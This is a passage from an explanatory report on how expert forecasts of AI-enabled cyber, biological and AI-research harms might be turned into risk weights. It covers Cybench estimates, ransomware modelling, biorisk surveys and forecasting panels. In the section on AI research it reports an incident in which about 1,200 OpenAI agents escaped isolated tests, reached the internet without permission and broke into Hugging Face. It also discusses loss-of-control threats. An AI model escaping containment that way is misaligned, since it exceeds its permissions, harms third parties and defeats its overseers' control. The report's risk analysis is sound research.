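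The discussion probably widened the gap. One member of group B wrote next to their answer for the hardest problem that the discussion had made them think more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was difficult. On the second-hardest problem, a member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%. But with so few people, the sceptics may have ended up in the same group by chance. If the organisers had run only one group, they would probably have reported a much narrower range, with no sign that another group might have reached different estimates.

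Murray and colleagues suggest treating group B's answers as a conservative lower bound. But even group B's 38% could be too high, because the problems came in order of difficulty and some participants said they felt a pull to raise their answer with each problem.

The problems were also imperfectly ordered by difficulty. Group A's average estimate fell slightly from the second problem to the third, which had taken humans about three times as long. One expert, whose estimate fell from 45% to 40%, thought the third problem needed less creativity and was merely more tedious. The question assumed that a model that could solve the third problem could also solve the second, so the estimate should not have fallen.

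Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between a test result and what experts think it means in the real world. They argue that more puzzles of the same kind won't close this gap, and they prefer tests that resemble the real task and studies that measure uplift directly. Some of the disagreement could also come from the wording. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the problem every time or had done so once.

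### Nine experts on a complete attack

The second study covers whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack by a criminal group on a small or medium-sized business. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts.

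Even one scenario took a lot of work. The experts estimated each of the model's ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates required four numbers, so an expert had to supply 200 numbers, along with written reasons. After a discussion led by superforecasters, the experts went through them all again in a second round. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time.

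The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for the probabilities that individual steps would succeed. For quantities, the spread also grew as the test problems got harder. Some of the spread may reflect real uncertainty about how criminals behave, and an AI's ability to solve a security puzzle offers little evidence about that. Several experts doubted that AI would bring in many new attackers, because getting accepted by an established ransomware gang is a bigger barrier than technical skill. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang. The experts also disagreed about the number of attacks, because AI could automate much of the slow technical work, but a group might not want to attack more often if that drew attention to it.

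Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' estimates may also have varied less for probabilities because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can multiply its success rate by at most 2.5, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit. The narrower spread for probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the experts understood the technical steps better.

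The probability of getting the victim to pay was one of those the experts disagreed about most. Many found it hard to say whether a model that was good at security puzzles would also be good at negotiating a ransom. In older models, most skills tended to improve together. The experts thought this link had weakened as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model excellent at technical work without making it much better at writing.

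The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, since disagreeing with the group is a reason for doubt. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seem to have allowed for the disagreement and others hardly at all. The correlation does not measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. There were simpler lapses too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability for one factor.

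### From a range to a yearly loss

The researchers could not simply multiply the experts' best guesses together. When people give a best guess, they tend to give the value that they consider most likely, which can be well below the average if the range stretches much further up than down. So the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For probabilities they used a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities they used a related form called PERT, whose mean is

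μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here m is the most likely value, and a and b are the lower and upper limits, which the researchers adjusted to match the expert's range and stated confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 200 criminal groups and the adjusted limits are 100 and 900. The mean is (100 + 4 × 200 + 900)/6, or 300 groups, which is 50% more than the best guess.

A computer then picks an expert at random and draws one value from each of that expert's distributions. It multiplies these values, following the earlier formula for expected harm, to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of losses that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

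The more steps an attack has, the more the multiplication magnifies small differences in the estimates for each step. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 70%, the whole attack's chance of success rises from about 3% to 17%. An expert who expects AI to raise the chance at each step only to 55% gets about 5%.

With AI, more than three quarters of the human panel's simulated losses were below the average, because a minority of very high losses pulled it up. A risk weight based on this average would depend heavily on the upper ends of the experts' ranges, which are probably the parts they knew least about.

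### From a yearly loss to a risk weight

This example works through the remaining steps using the pilot's answers and some invented figures. Suppose 1,000 attacks a year reach the malware step, each success there costs the victim $1 million, and AI changes only the success rate at that step. Without AI, 25% of these attacks succeed, for a yearly loss of $250 million. If the attackers have a model that can solve the hardest puzzle in the pilot, the loss rises to $380 million using group B's estimate of 38%, or $720 million using group A's estimate of 72%. The added harm is therefore $130 million using group B's estimate and $470 million using group A's.

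Now suppose that a similar exercise puts the added harm from biological capability at $300 million. Cyber's weight is then 130/430, or 0.30, with group B's answers and 470/770, or 0.61, with group A's. In the earlier example, models X and Y tied when biology's weight was about 0.54. Biology's weight here is 0.70 with group B's answers, which makes X look more dangerous, but 0.39 with group A's, which makes Y look more dangerous.

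Nobody has the matching figure for biology, and the cyber figure is incomplete because it covers only one of many kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues say they often had to narrow a scenario further to make it accurate. The human panel's scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, is also far from catastrophic. The study's two power grid scenarios are closer to a catastrophe, but no human panel estimated how much AI would add to them.

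The method is also likely to miss extreme losses, because the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about averages. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, very costly attacks separately. For a catastrophe index, doing so would probably matter more than estimating ordinary attacks more precisely.

The estimates hold defences constant and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model. If developers were much better at blocking help with biological weapons than help with hacking, weights that ignored safeguards would overweight biology. The opposite mistake is also possible, which is one reason for organisers to say whether a weight describes what a model could do or what people could get it to do despite its safeguards.

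Finally, a real model has to be matched to one of the levels in the questions, which is difficult because models do not solve problems strictly in order of difficulty. BountyBench, the study's other benchmark, uses real software flaws that companies or projects paid people to report. The researchers ranked its 47 problems by difficulty. The best AI system they knew of had solved five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113, and the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest problems because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder problems. The researchers call this procedure imperfect, but it is hard to see a good alternative while the question to the experts assumes that a model able to solve one problem can also solve all the easier ones.

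### What changed when models solved Cybench

In early 2025, leading models solved about 20% of Cybench problems. By the time of the December study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% to 60%, depending on the source. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved all 35 Cybench problems it tried, in each of ten attempts. The company said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the most advanced models' abilities.

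Other results depend on the set-up but show the same trend. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small cybersecurity model, reports that the best systems went from solving under 20% of a set of 33 Cybench problems to over 80% in two years, with three attempts at each. It also uses a harder version, which splits the problems into 171 guided parts and allows one attempt at each on a small budget. The strongest model in that comparison scored 56.1%. Cybench can therefore still separate some models if testers are strict enough, but solving a problem under those limits means something different from solving it with a large budget.

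The pilot's figure of 40% to 65% was a forecast for a hypothetical model that solves the whole benchmark. Such models now exist, and they all get the same estimate, even if one is much better at attacking real systems. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some people thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, partly because many of the tests they compared were close to solved and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Newer and harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning known software flaws into working attacks. A risk estimate based on Cybench would have shown little or no difference between the two models.

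The estimate for a model that solves everything may also be too low for today's models. In the methodology paper's version of the question, experts must assume that a model mostly fails on anything harder than the stated problem. Mythos Preview has gone well beyond that. According to Anthropic's system card, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The estimate could instead be too high, because developers may have trained models on the published puzzles. Murray and colleagues list this as one way a benchmark can become saturated, and a model that got a perfect score this way would be less capable than the experts assumed.

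The simulated network required the model to link many steps across several machines, which is roughly what the pilot's group B said the puzzles left out, so the result shifts the evidence somewhat towards group A. But the simulations had no active defences and little security monitoring, and Anthropic concluded only that the model could carry out attacks on its own against small, weakly defended company networks. An early version also failed to finish a simulation involving industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic released to selected partners in April completed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which no other model had managed, in three of ten attempts.

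Researchers can move to harder tests. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 highlights four cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer tests that helped show Mythos Preview's lead. But the experts' estimates do not carry over to a new test, and a new round of estimates for a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who are hard to recruit. The methodology paper advises using only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum. Cybench met that condition when the December study came out but no longer did four months later.

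One possible solution is to define ability levels on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI has built one for cyber from about fifteen benchmarks and can add harder tests as models solve the old ones. The drawback is that a cybersecurity expert has very little basis for picturing a model that scores "ten points higher on the index", whereas they can read a puzzle and picture a model that solves it.

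## Forecasts of harm from AI in biology and AI research

The worked example for cyber offence used an invented figure for biology, but experts have estimated a similar figure. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025 by Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert thought that if AI passed certain tests, the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI research, and one would be hard to get because much of the harm people fear from it would come through the other abilities it speeds up, including biology and cyber offence.

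### The biology survey

The participants first estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a stated capability by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% in this scenario, and it rose by a similar amount in some of the others. These increases can't simply be added together, because a model good enough to pass one of the tests would probably pass several.

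Of the experts, 59% knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity, and 78% had a doctorate. The Institute recruited some of them from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already take the risk seriously. The generalists, invited for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers. This is mildly reassuring because generalists usually give catastrophes lower probabilities than specialists do.

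The Institute's summary chart gives a 95% confidence interval for each median, but doesn't show how much the individual experts disagreed. The interval can be fairly narrow even if their forecasts range from 0.01% to 10%.

The experts' median forecast was 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, but 1.5% when they assumed that a model did well on a troubleshooting test. This looks odd, because actual success by that many non-experts seems much more alarming than a test score. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign that AI had advanced in many other ways as well, in which case some of the 1.5% reflects risk from those other capabilities.

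The experts also estimated how much two safeguards would help in the influenza scenario. Under the first, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and stop users from bypassing the models' refusals. Under the second, major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. Biology's contribution to a set of risk weights could therefore differ by a factor of ten depending on whether the organisers assume these safeguards are in place.

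Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team of virologists. AI had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long questions about biological threats. The influenza condition concerns what people can do at a laboratory bench, so testing it requires a laboratory trial.

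Experts who learn that a model passed the test five years early may think less of the test instead of raising their estimate of the yearly epidemic risk to 1.5%. Only asking them again would show which. The early pass also makes the survey less useful for weighting. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is the estimated added risk from a capability that AI reached in 2025, and today's leading models presumably all have it. A new survey would have to ask about a more advanced capability.

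### An estimate for lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) arrived at a similar increase by making estimates for the stages of an attack. The report covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic, so it leaves out state programmes and non-contagious agents such as anthrax.

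Righetti's model has six quantities: how many people have a relevant education, what share of them could do the laboratory work, what share would fail or get caught for other reasons, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. He estimated these from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews with experts and a forecasting survey.

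He defined the high level of capability by two results: AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates in a controlled trial to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. If AI achieved both and nobody added safeguards, he estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI could also help to identify dangerous viruses, expected deaths might reach 50,000 a year.

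These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the new capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them, so the top of the first range is above his central estimate with them. The same unknowns, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, affect both figures, so this overlap doesn't mean that AI might well make no difference. If ten times as many people want to start one as Righetti thinks, both probabilities rise about tenfold, and so does the gap between them. His ratio of about seven is therefore more certain than his gap of 0.85 percentage points, but the formula for risk weights uses the gap.

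Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. That increase of 6,000 is half of Righetti's 12,000. Their rough agreement with him is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be, because they were reviewing his work. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped Righetti run a forecasting survey, so the two projects are not entirely separate.

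Lone attackers are only one possible source of the epidemics that Williams and colleagues asked about, so Righetti's probabilities should be lower than theirs, and they are. The two sets of figures are reasonably consistent, at least on the chance of an epidemic.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

The best recent forecasts of catastrophe from AI in general come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design. Every month or so, computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public answer a new set of questions, called a wave, and give written reasons for their answers. Many participants return, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves.

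The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated, under two scenarios, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

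| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Without assuming either scenario, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Institute's later post on its forecasting dashboard.

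Panellists also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. The Institute divided each expert's figure for AI by that expert's figure for all causes through 2100. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it will become so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that risks such as nuclear war or natural pandemics would remain substantial on their own. Some of the disagreement may be about classification, because two people who expect the same pandemic, in which AI plays a small part, could differ on whether to count it as caused by AI.

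The slow scenario may also be a poor baseline. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online critic objected that the scenario's original wording already described something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. If panellists had such a system in mind, the gap between their forecasts for slow and rapid progress understates how much risk AI adds compared with much weaker systems.

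Wave 9 also included a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Weights based on these answers would favour cyber over biology, probably because the threshold is so low.

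### What the panel forecast about AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute devoted wave 4 of LEAP, in November and December 2025, to AI research. It wanted forecasts about AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which some experts expect to cause an explosion of AI capabilities. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the main results.

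The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The experts disagreed a lot, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

The other forecasts concerned the AI industry. The median expert expected the value of the top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, and the capacity of the world's largest data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the same date. The median expert also expected entry-level workers to still make up only about 7% of new hires at big technology companies. These are sensible signs to watch if AI is taking over research work, but none of them is a harm, and the forecasts don't show whether experts expect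 automated AI research to kill anyone.

According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of research and development work that the company's AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A panel asked today to imagine AI with "high" research ability would need a very different description from a panel asked in 2025.

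### Why AI research is the hardest capability to weight

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which a model that is very good at improving AI could indirectly lead to harm. It could make other dangers arrive sooner, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, leaving society less time to prepare. People could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something is going wrong in AI development. Whoever has the best systems could gain so much power that courts, rivals or other branches of government could no longer check them.

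Harms that AI research brings forward can enter a set of risk weights twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving AI from a low to a high level would add 12,000 expected deaths a year for biology and 5,000 for cyber. High ability at AI research makes it 50 percentage points more likely that AI reaches each of those high levels within the forecast period. It also adds 2,000 deaths of its own, through loss of control. An expert who starts with everything at the low level would then estimate the harm from AI research as

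0.5 × 12,000 + 0.5 × 5,000 + 2,000 = 10,500

The three answers add up to 27,500 deaths, and AI research gets a weight of 0.38. But if all three capabilities reached the high level, the total would be only 19,000, because the sum counts 8,500 deaths from biology and cyber twice. The same expert beliefs give AI research a weight of 0.11 if it gets credit only for its own 2,000 deaths.

The right weight depends on the score's purpose. A company deciding whether to release a model next week probably wants a weight of about 0.11, since the biology score already includes the model's present skill at biology, and the company can test the model's successors when they exist. A government that wants early warning of future risks has good reason to prefer 0.38, but it shouldn't add up the scores of successive models as though each measured a separate danger.

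Even the harms specific to AI research are hard to separate from harms in other domains. Chan and colleagues illustrate AI systems escaping oversight with an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents escaped by hacking, so an analyst could just as well classify the incident as a cyber harm.

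The end date of a forecast also matters more for AI research than for other capabilities. If automating AI research brings a dangerous biological capability forward from 2040 to 2030, it adds a great deal to the risk by 2035 but much less to the risk by 2100, unless the early arrival itself increases the risk. Chan and colleagues think it could, because some defences can't speed up as much as the threats. For example, AI might help design vaccines faster, but people still have to manufacture and distribute them. Panellists in LEAP's ninth wave gave a similar reason for expecting more risk from rapid progress.

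The difference in risk between LEAP's slow and rapid progress scenarios can't be used as the figure for AI research. In the rapid scenario, AI is also better at biology, hacking, persuasion and physical work, and all of these contribute to the extra 4 points of risk by 2050. Rapid progress also doesn't have to come from automated research, since companies could achieve it by spending more on computing power.

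### Studies that come closer to isolating it

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is good evidence that people in the field would give it more than zero weight. But the interviews did not produce probabilities, and the sample leans towards people interested in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many because they had published on it or because other participants suggested them.

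Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If they are right, an index that covers only public models would miss the systems that matter most for scoring this capability, however well the experts had chosen its weight.

The closest thing to a separate forecast is the small pilot survey in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), where the path from AI research to harm has two links. The participants estimated whether automated research would make AI progress at least three times faster before 2029, and then how likely various extreme events would be if it did. If better research skill causes harm only by speeding up progress, its contribution is

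[P(speed-up | high skill) − P(speed-up | low skill)] × [P(harm | speed-up) − P(harm | no speed-up)]

For the first link, the median expert gave a threefold speed-up a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the figures were 20.5% and 18%. That assumption therefore changed the superforecasters' forecast substantially but barely affected the experts'.

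The two groups disagreed much more about the second link. The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median forecast for each event was over 18%, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. A speed-up raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions.

Suppose both groups thought a speed-up would double the chance of a COVID-scale disaster, from 18% to 36% for the experts and from 0.5% to 1% for the superforecasters. For the experts, the added risk would be 0.5 percentage points times 18 percentage points, or 0.09 percentage points. For the superforecasters, it would be 10 percentage points times 0.5 percentage points, or 0.05 percentage points. The two groups could therefore attribute similar absolute amounts of risk to AI research despite having very different forecasts.

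Using these numbers as weights would be unwise. METR warns that some of its medians are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts' estimate of half a point is probably too low. It compares a scenario in which AI beats human researchers with what the experts already expected, and if they thought AI would probably reach that level, their baseline already included most of the effect. Asking them to compare it with a stated low level of AI capability would have avoided this. Doubling energy use is also not necessarily harmful, since it might happen in a very good year.

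### Putting the forecasts on one scale

Expected deaths per year are the obvious common unit. In the biology survey, an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people comes to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. In LEAP, a 4% chance that a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people) dies comes to 32 million expected deaths, or about 1.3 million a year until 2050.

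| Source | What changes | Added chance | Size of event | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches top virologists on a test | 1.2 points in one year | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 1,200 |
| Righetti | AI helps lone attackers with laboratory work and planning | 0.85 points a year | Estimated separately | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.5 points a year | Estimated separately | 6,000 |
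| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP wave 9 | AI progress is rapid instead of slow | 4 points by 2050 | More than 10% of humanity | At least 1.3 million |

A naive reading of the table implies that rapid AI progress is about a thousand times as dangerous as better biological skill. If AI research were treated as the sole cause of rapid progress, its weight would be 0.999.

Most of that ratio comes from the thresholds. The 1,200 expected deaths a year is only a minimum. Righetti instead estimates how many people an epidemic would kill, and gets ten times as many deaths from a smaller increase in probability. If one in a hundred of the added epidemics in the biology survey killed a tenth of humanity, those would add 96,000 expected deaths a year, 80 times the minimum. The experts did not give separate forecasts for epidemics of that size, so their answers can't be used to test this assumption.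 The 24-risk Delphi study doesn't help much, because its threshold for catastrophe is more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which differs from both of the others.

The conditions differ just as much. The biology figure is the effect of one test result on one kind of harm in 2028, while LEAP's is the cumulative effect over 25 years of AI getting better at nearly everything. LEAP's figure already includes epidemics that AI helps to cause, so the figures for biology and AI research are not separate parts of one total. The biology figure is also measured against what the experts expected to happen anyway, while LEAP's is measured against a deliberately slow scenario, which makes its gap wider. Biosecurity specialists answered the biology questions, and a panel chosen mainly for its knowledge of AI and economics answered LEAP's.

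Cybercrime losses can be put on the same scale, but the result depends on how dollars are converted to deaths. The median expert in LEAP's ninth wave expected Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress. At the $2.2 million per death that the Forecasting Research Institute uses elsewhere, the $24 billion difference is equivalent to about 11,000 deaths, close to Righetti's figure for biology. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, and at that rate the difference is equivalent to only about 2,900 deaths. Much of the extra loss would also come from fraud against individuals, which hardly belongs in an index of catastrophic risk.

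An index that counts only deaths leaves out some of the harm that people fear most from automated AI research. Concentration of power was among the concerns that Field and colleagues' participants raised most often. LEAP's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That could happen without any deaths, and the index would then give it no weight.

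A single panel could remove many of these mismatches by forecasting the same harms, for the same year, for each capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard already does part of this, since its AI forecasters use common severity thresholds for epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents in which AI systems act against people's intentions. But its conditional forecasts depend on one index of general ability rather than on each capability. For AI research, organisers would need to ask the question twice, once letting biology and cyber skills improve as a result and once keeping them at today's level. The difference between the answers would show how much of the harm comes through those skills. The second version, though, assumes a lopsided system that can do the work of a leading AI company but never makes the next model better at biology.

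## How far experts disagree, and about what

Most of the forecasts so far have been medians, which can hide large differences between people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters argued for months about the chance of global disasters. Figures in *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the answers, imply that forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to more than one in three, even excluding the highest 5% and lowest 5%.

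Risk weights depend only on how the risks compare with one another, so two experts can agree on the weights even if one's estimate of every risk is a hundred times the other's. But experts also disagree about the ratios between risks, so their weights differ too.

### Measuring disagreement across orders of magnitude

Percentage points are a poor unit for differences between experts' estimates. Suppose four experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 10% and 20%. The first two are 0.09 points apart and seem to agree, but one thinks the risk is ten times as likely as the other does. The last two are 10 points apart but differ only by a factor of two.

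The quartile ratio avoids this problem. It is the 75th percentile of the panel's answers divided by the 25th. If the middle half of the answers runs from 0.1% to 5%, the ratio is 50. A few extreme answers hardly affect it, but it can also fail to reflect a serious dissenting minority.

To use every answer, analysts can calculate the standard deviation of the answers' base-10 logarithms. Taking logarithms turns each tenfold increase into a step of 1, so 0.1% becomes −3, 1% becomes −2 and 10% becomes −1. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1 means that about two thirds of the answers lie within a factor of ten of the median.

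Measured as a yearly risk of extinction from AI, the tournament answer at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the answer at the 5th. The ratio for extinction from nuclear war was 5,760. If the base-10 logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, these ratios correspond to standard deviations of about 1.73 and 1.14. The true spread for AI is wider, because seven of the 163 answers were exactly zero and the analysis leaves them out, since zero has no logarithm.

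Disagreement within a group can be much larger than the gap between groups. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Institute, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. That eightfold gap is 0.9 on the logarithmic scale. For two groups of equal size, the share of the total variance that lies between them is roughly

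(gap / 2)² / (standard deviation)² = 0.45² / 1.73² ≈ 0.07

On this estimate, 93% of the variation is between people in the same group. The calculation is rough, partly because the spread includes experts on subjects other than AI. But whether to invite experts or superforecasters probably matters less than which individuals accept.

### Levels and ratios

Suppose three experts estimate how much a more capable AI system would raise the chance of each of two equally severe catastrophes, one through cyber offence and the other through AI research.

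| | Cyber | AI research | Cyber's weight | AI research's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Expert 3 | 1% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Experts 1 and 2 differ a hundredfold about both risks but imply exactly the same weights, because any factor that multiplies all of an expert's answers cancels out. Expert 3's answers lie between theirs on both risks, and so are the medians, but they rank the risks in the opposite order. Anyone who saw only the medians would conclude that the panel thought AI research four times as dangerous as cyber, when two of its three members think it half as dangerous.

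Some forecasters seem to give higher estimates than others across different risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants with high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A similar gap between groups appears in estimates of nuclear risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 specialists gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, while 41 superforecasters gave a median of 1%. Some of the gap over AI is therefore probably a general difference in how likely people think disasters are, and that part would cancel out of the weights.

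How much cancels depends on how closely the answers move together. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms for two risks, and r is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the logarithm of their ratio is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂)

In the tournament, the standard deviation of the log10 risk estimates was 1.73 for AI and 1.14 for nuclear war. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two, the standard deviation of the log10 ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 1.07, which means about two thirds of participants would have a ratio within a factor of 12 of the median. With no correlation, the factor would be more than 100. Even a strong correlation therefore leaves plenty of room for disagreement about which risk is greater.

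Disagreement about the level of a single risk remains in full when that risk is compared with others. Two people who agree about the risk from biology but differ a hundredfold about the risk from AI research also differ a hundredfold about the ratio between the two risks.

### Forecasts from the persuasion tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later joined mixed groups and forecast again. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

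The Institute offered prizes for persuasive written reasons. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole.

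A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Each expert figure comes from specialists in that risk. The numbers in brackets are the weights that the three medians in each column would imply, and the Institute did not calculate these weights.

| Risk | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
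|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% (0.31) | 12% (0.52) | 0.38% (0.82) | 3% (0.66) |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% (0.58) | 8% (0.35) | 0.074% (0.16) | 0.55% (0.12) |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% (0.12) | 3% (0.13) | 0.01% (0.02) | 1% (0.22) |

These weights are for whole risks, not AI capabilities, but they show that the two groups differ in how they rank the risks as well as in how high their estimates are overall. Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a likely cause of catastrophe, while the experts ranked them the other way round. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction but disagreed about which risk came second. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, writes that every group thought biological risk the least likely of the three to cause catastrophe or extinction, but the specialists' own medians for extinction don't fit that description.

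The expert rankings are not very reliable. Only seven biological experts completed the final survey. The Institute also kept the two questions about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared that discussing them might spread dangerous ideas. The expert columns combine different people's answers, so the ratios may not match any single expert's view.

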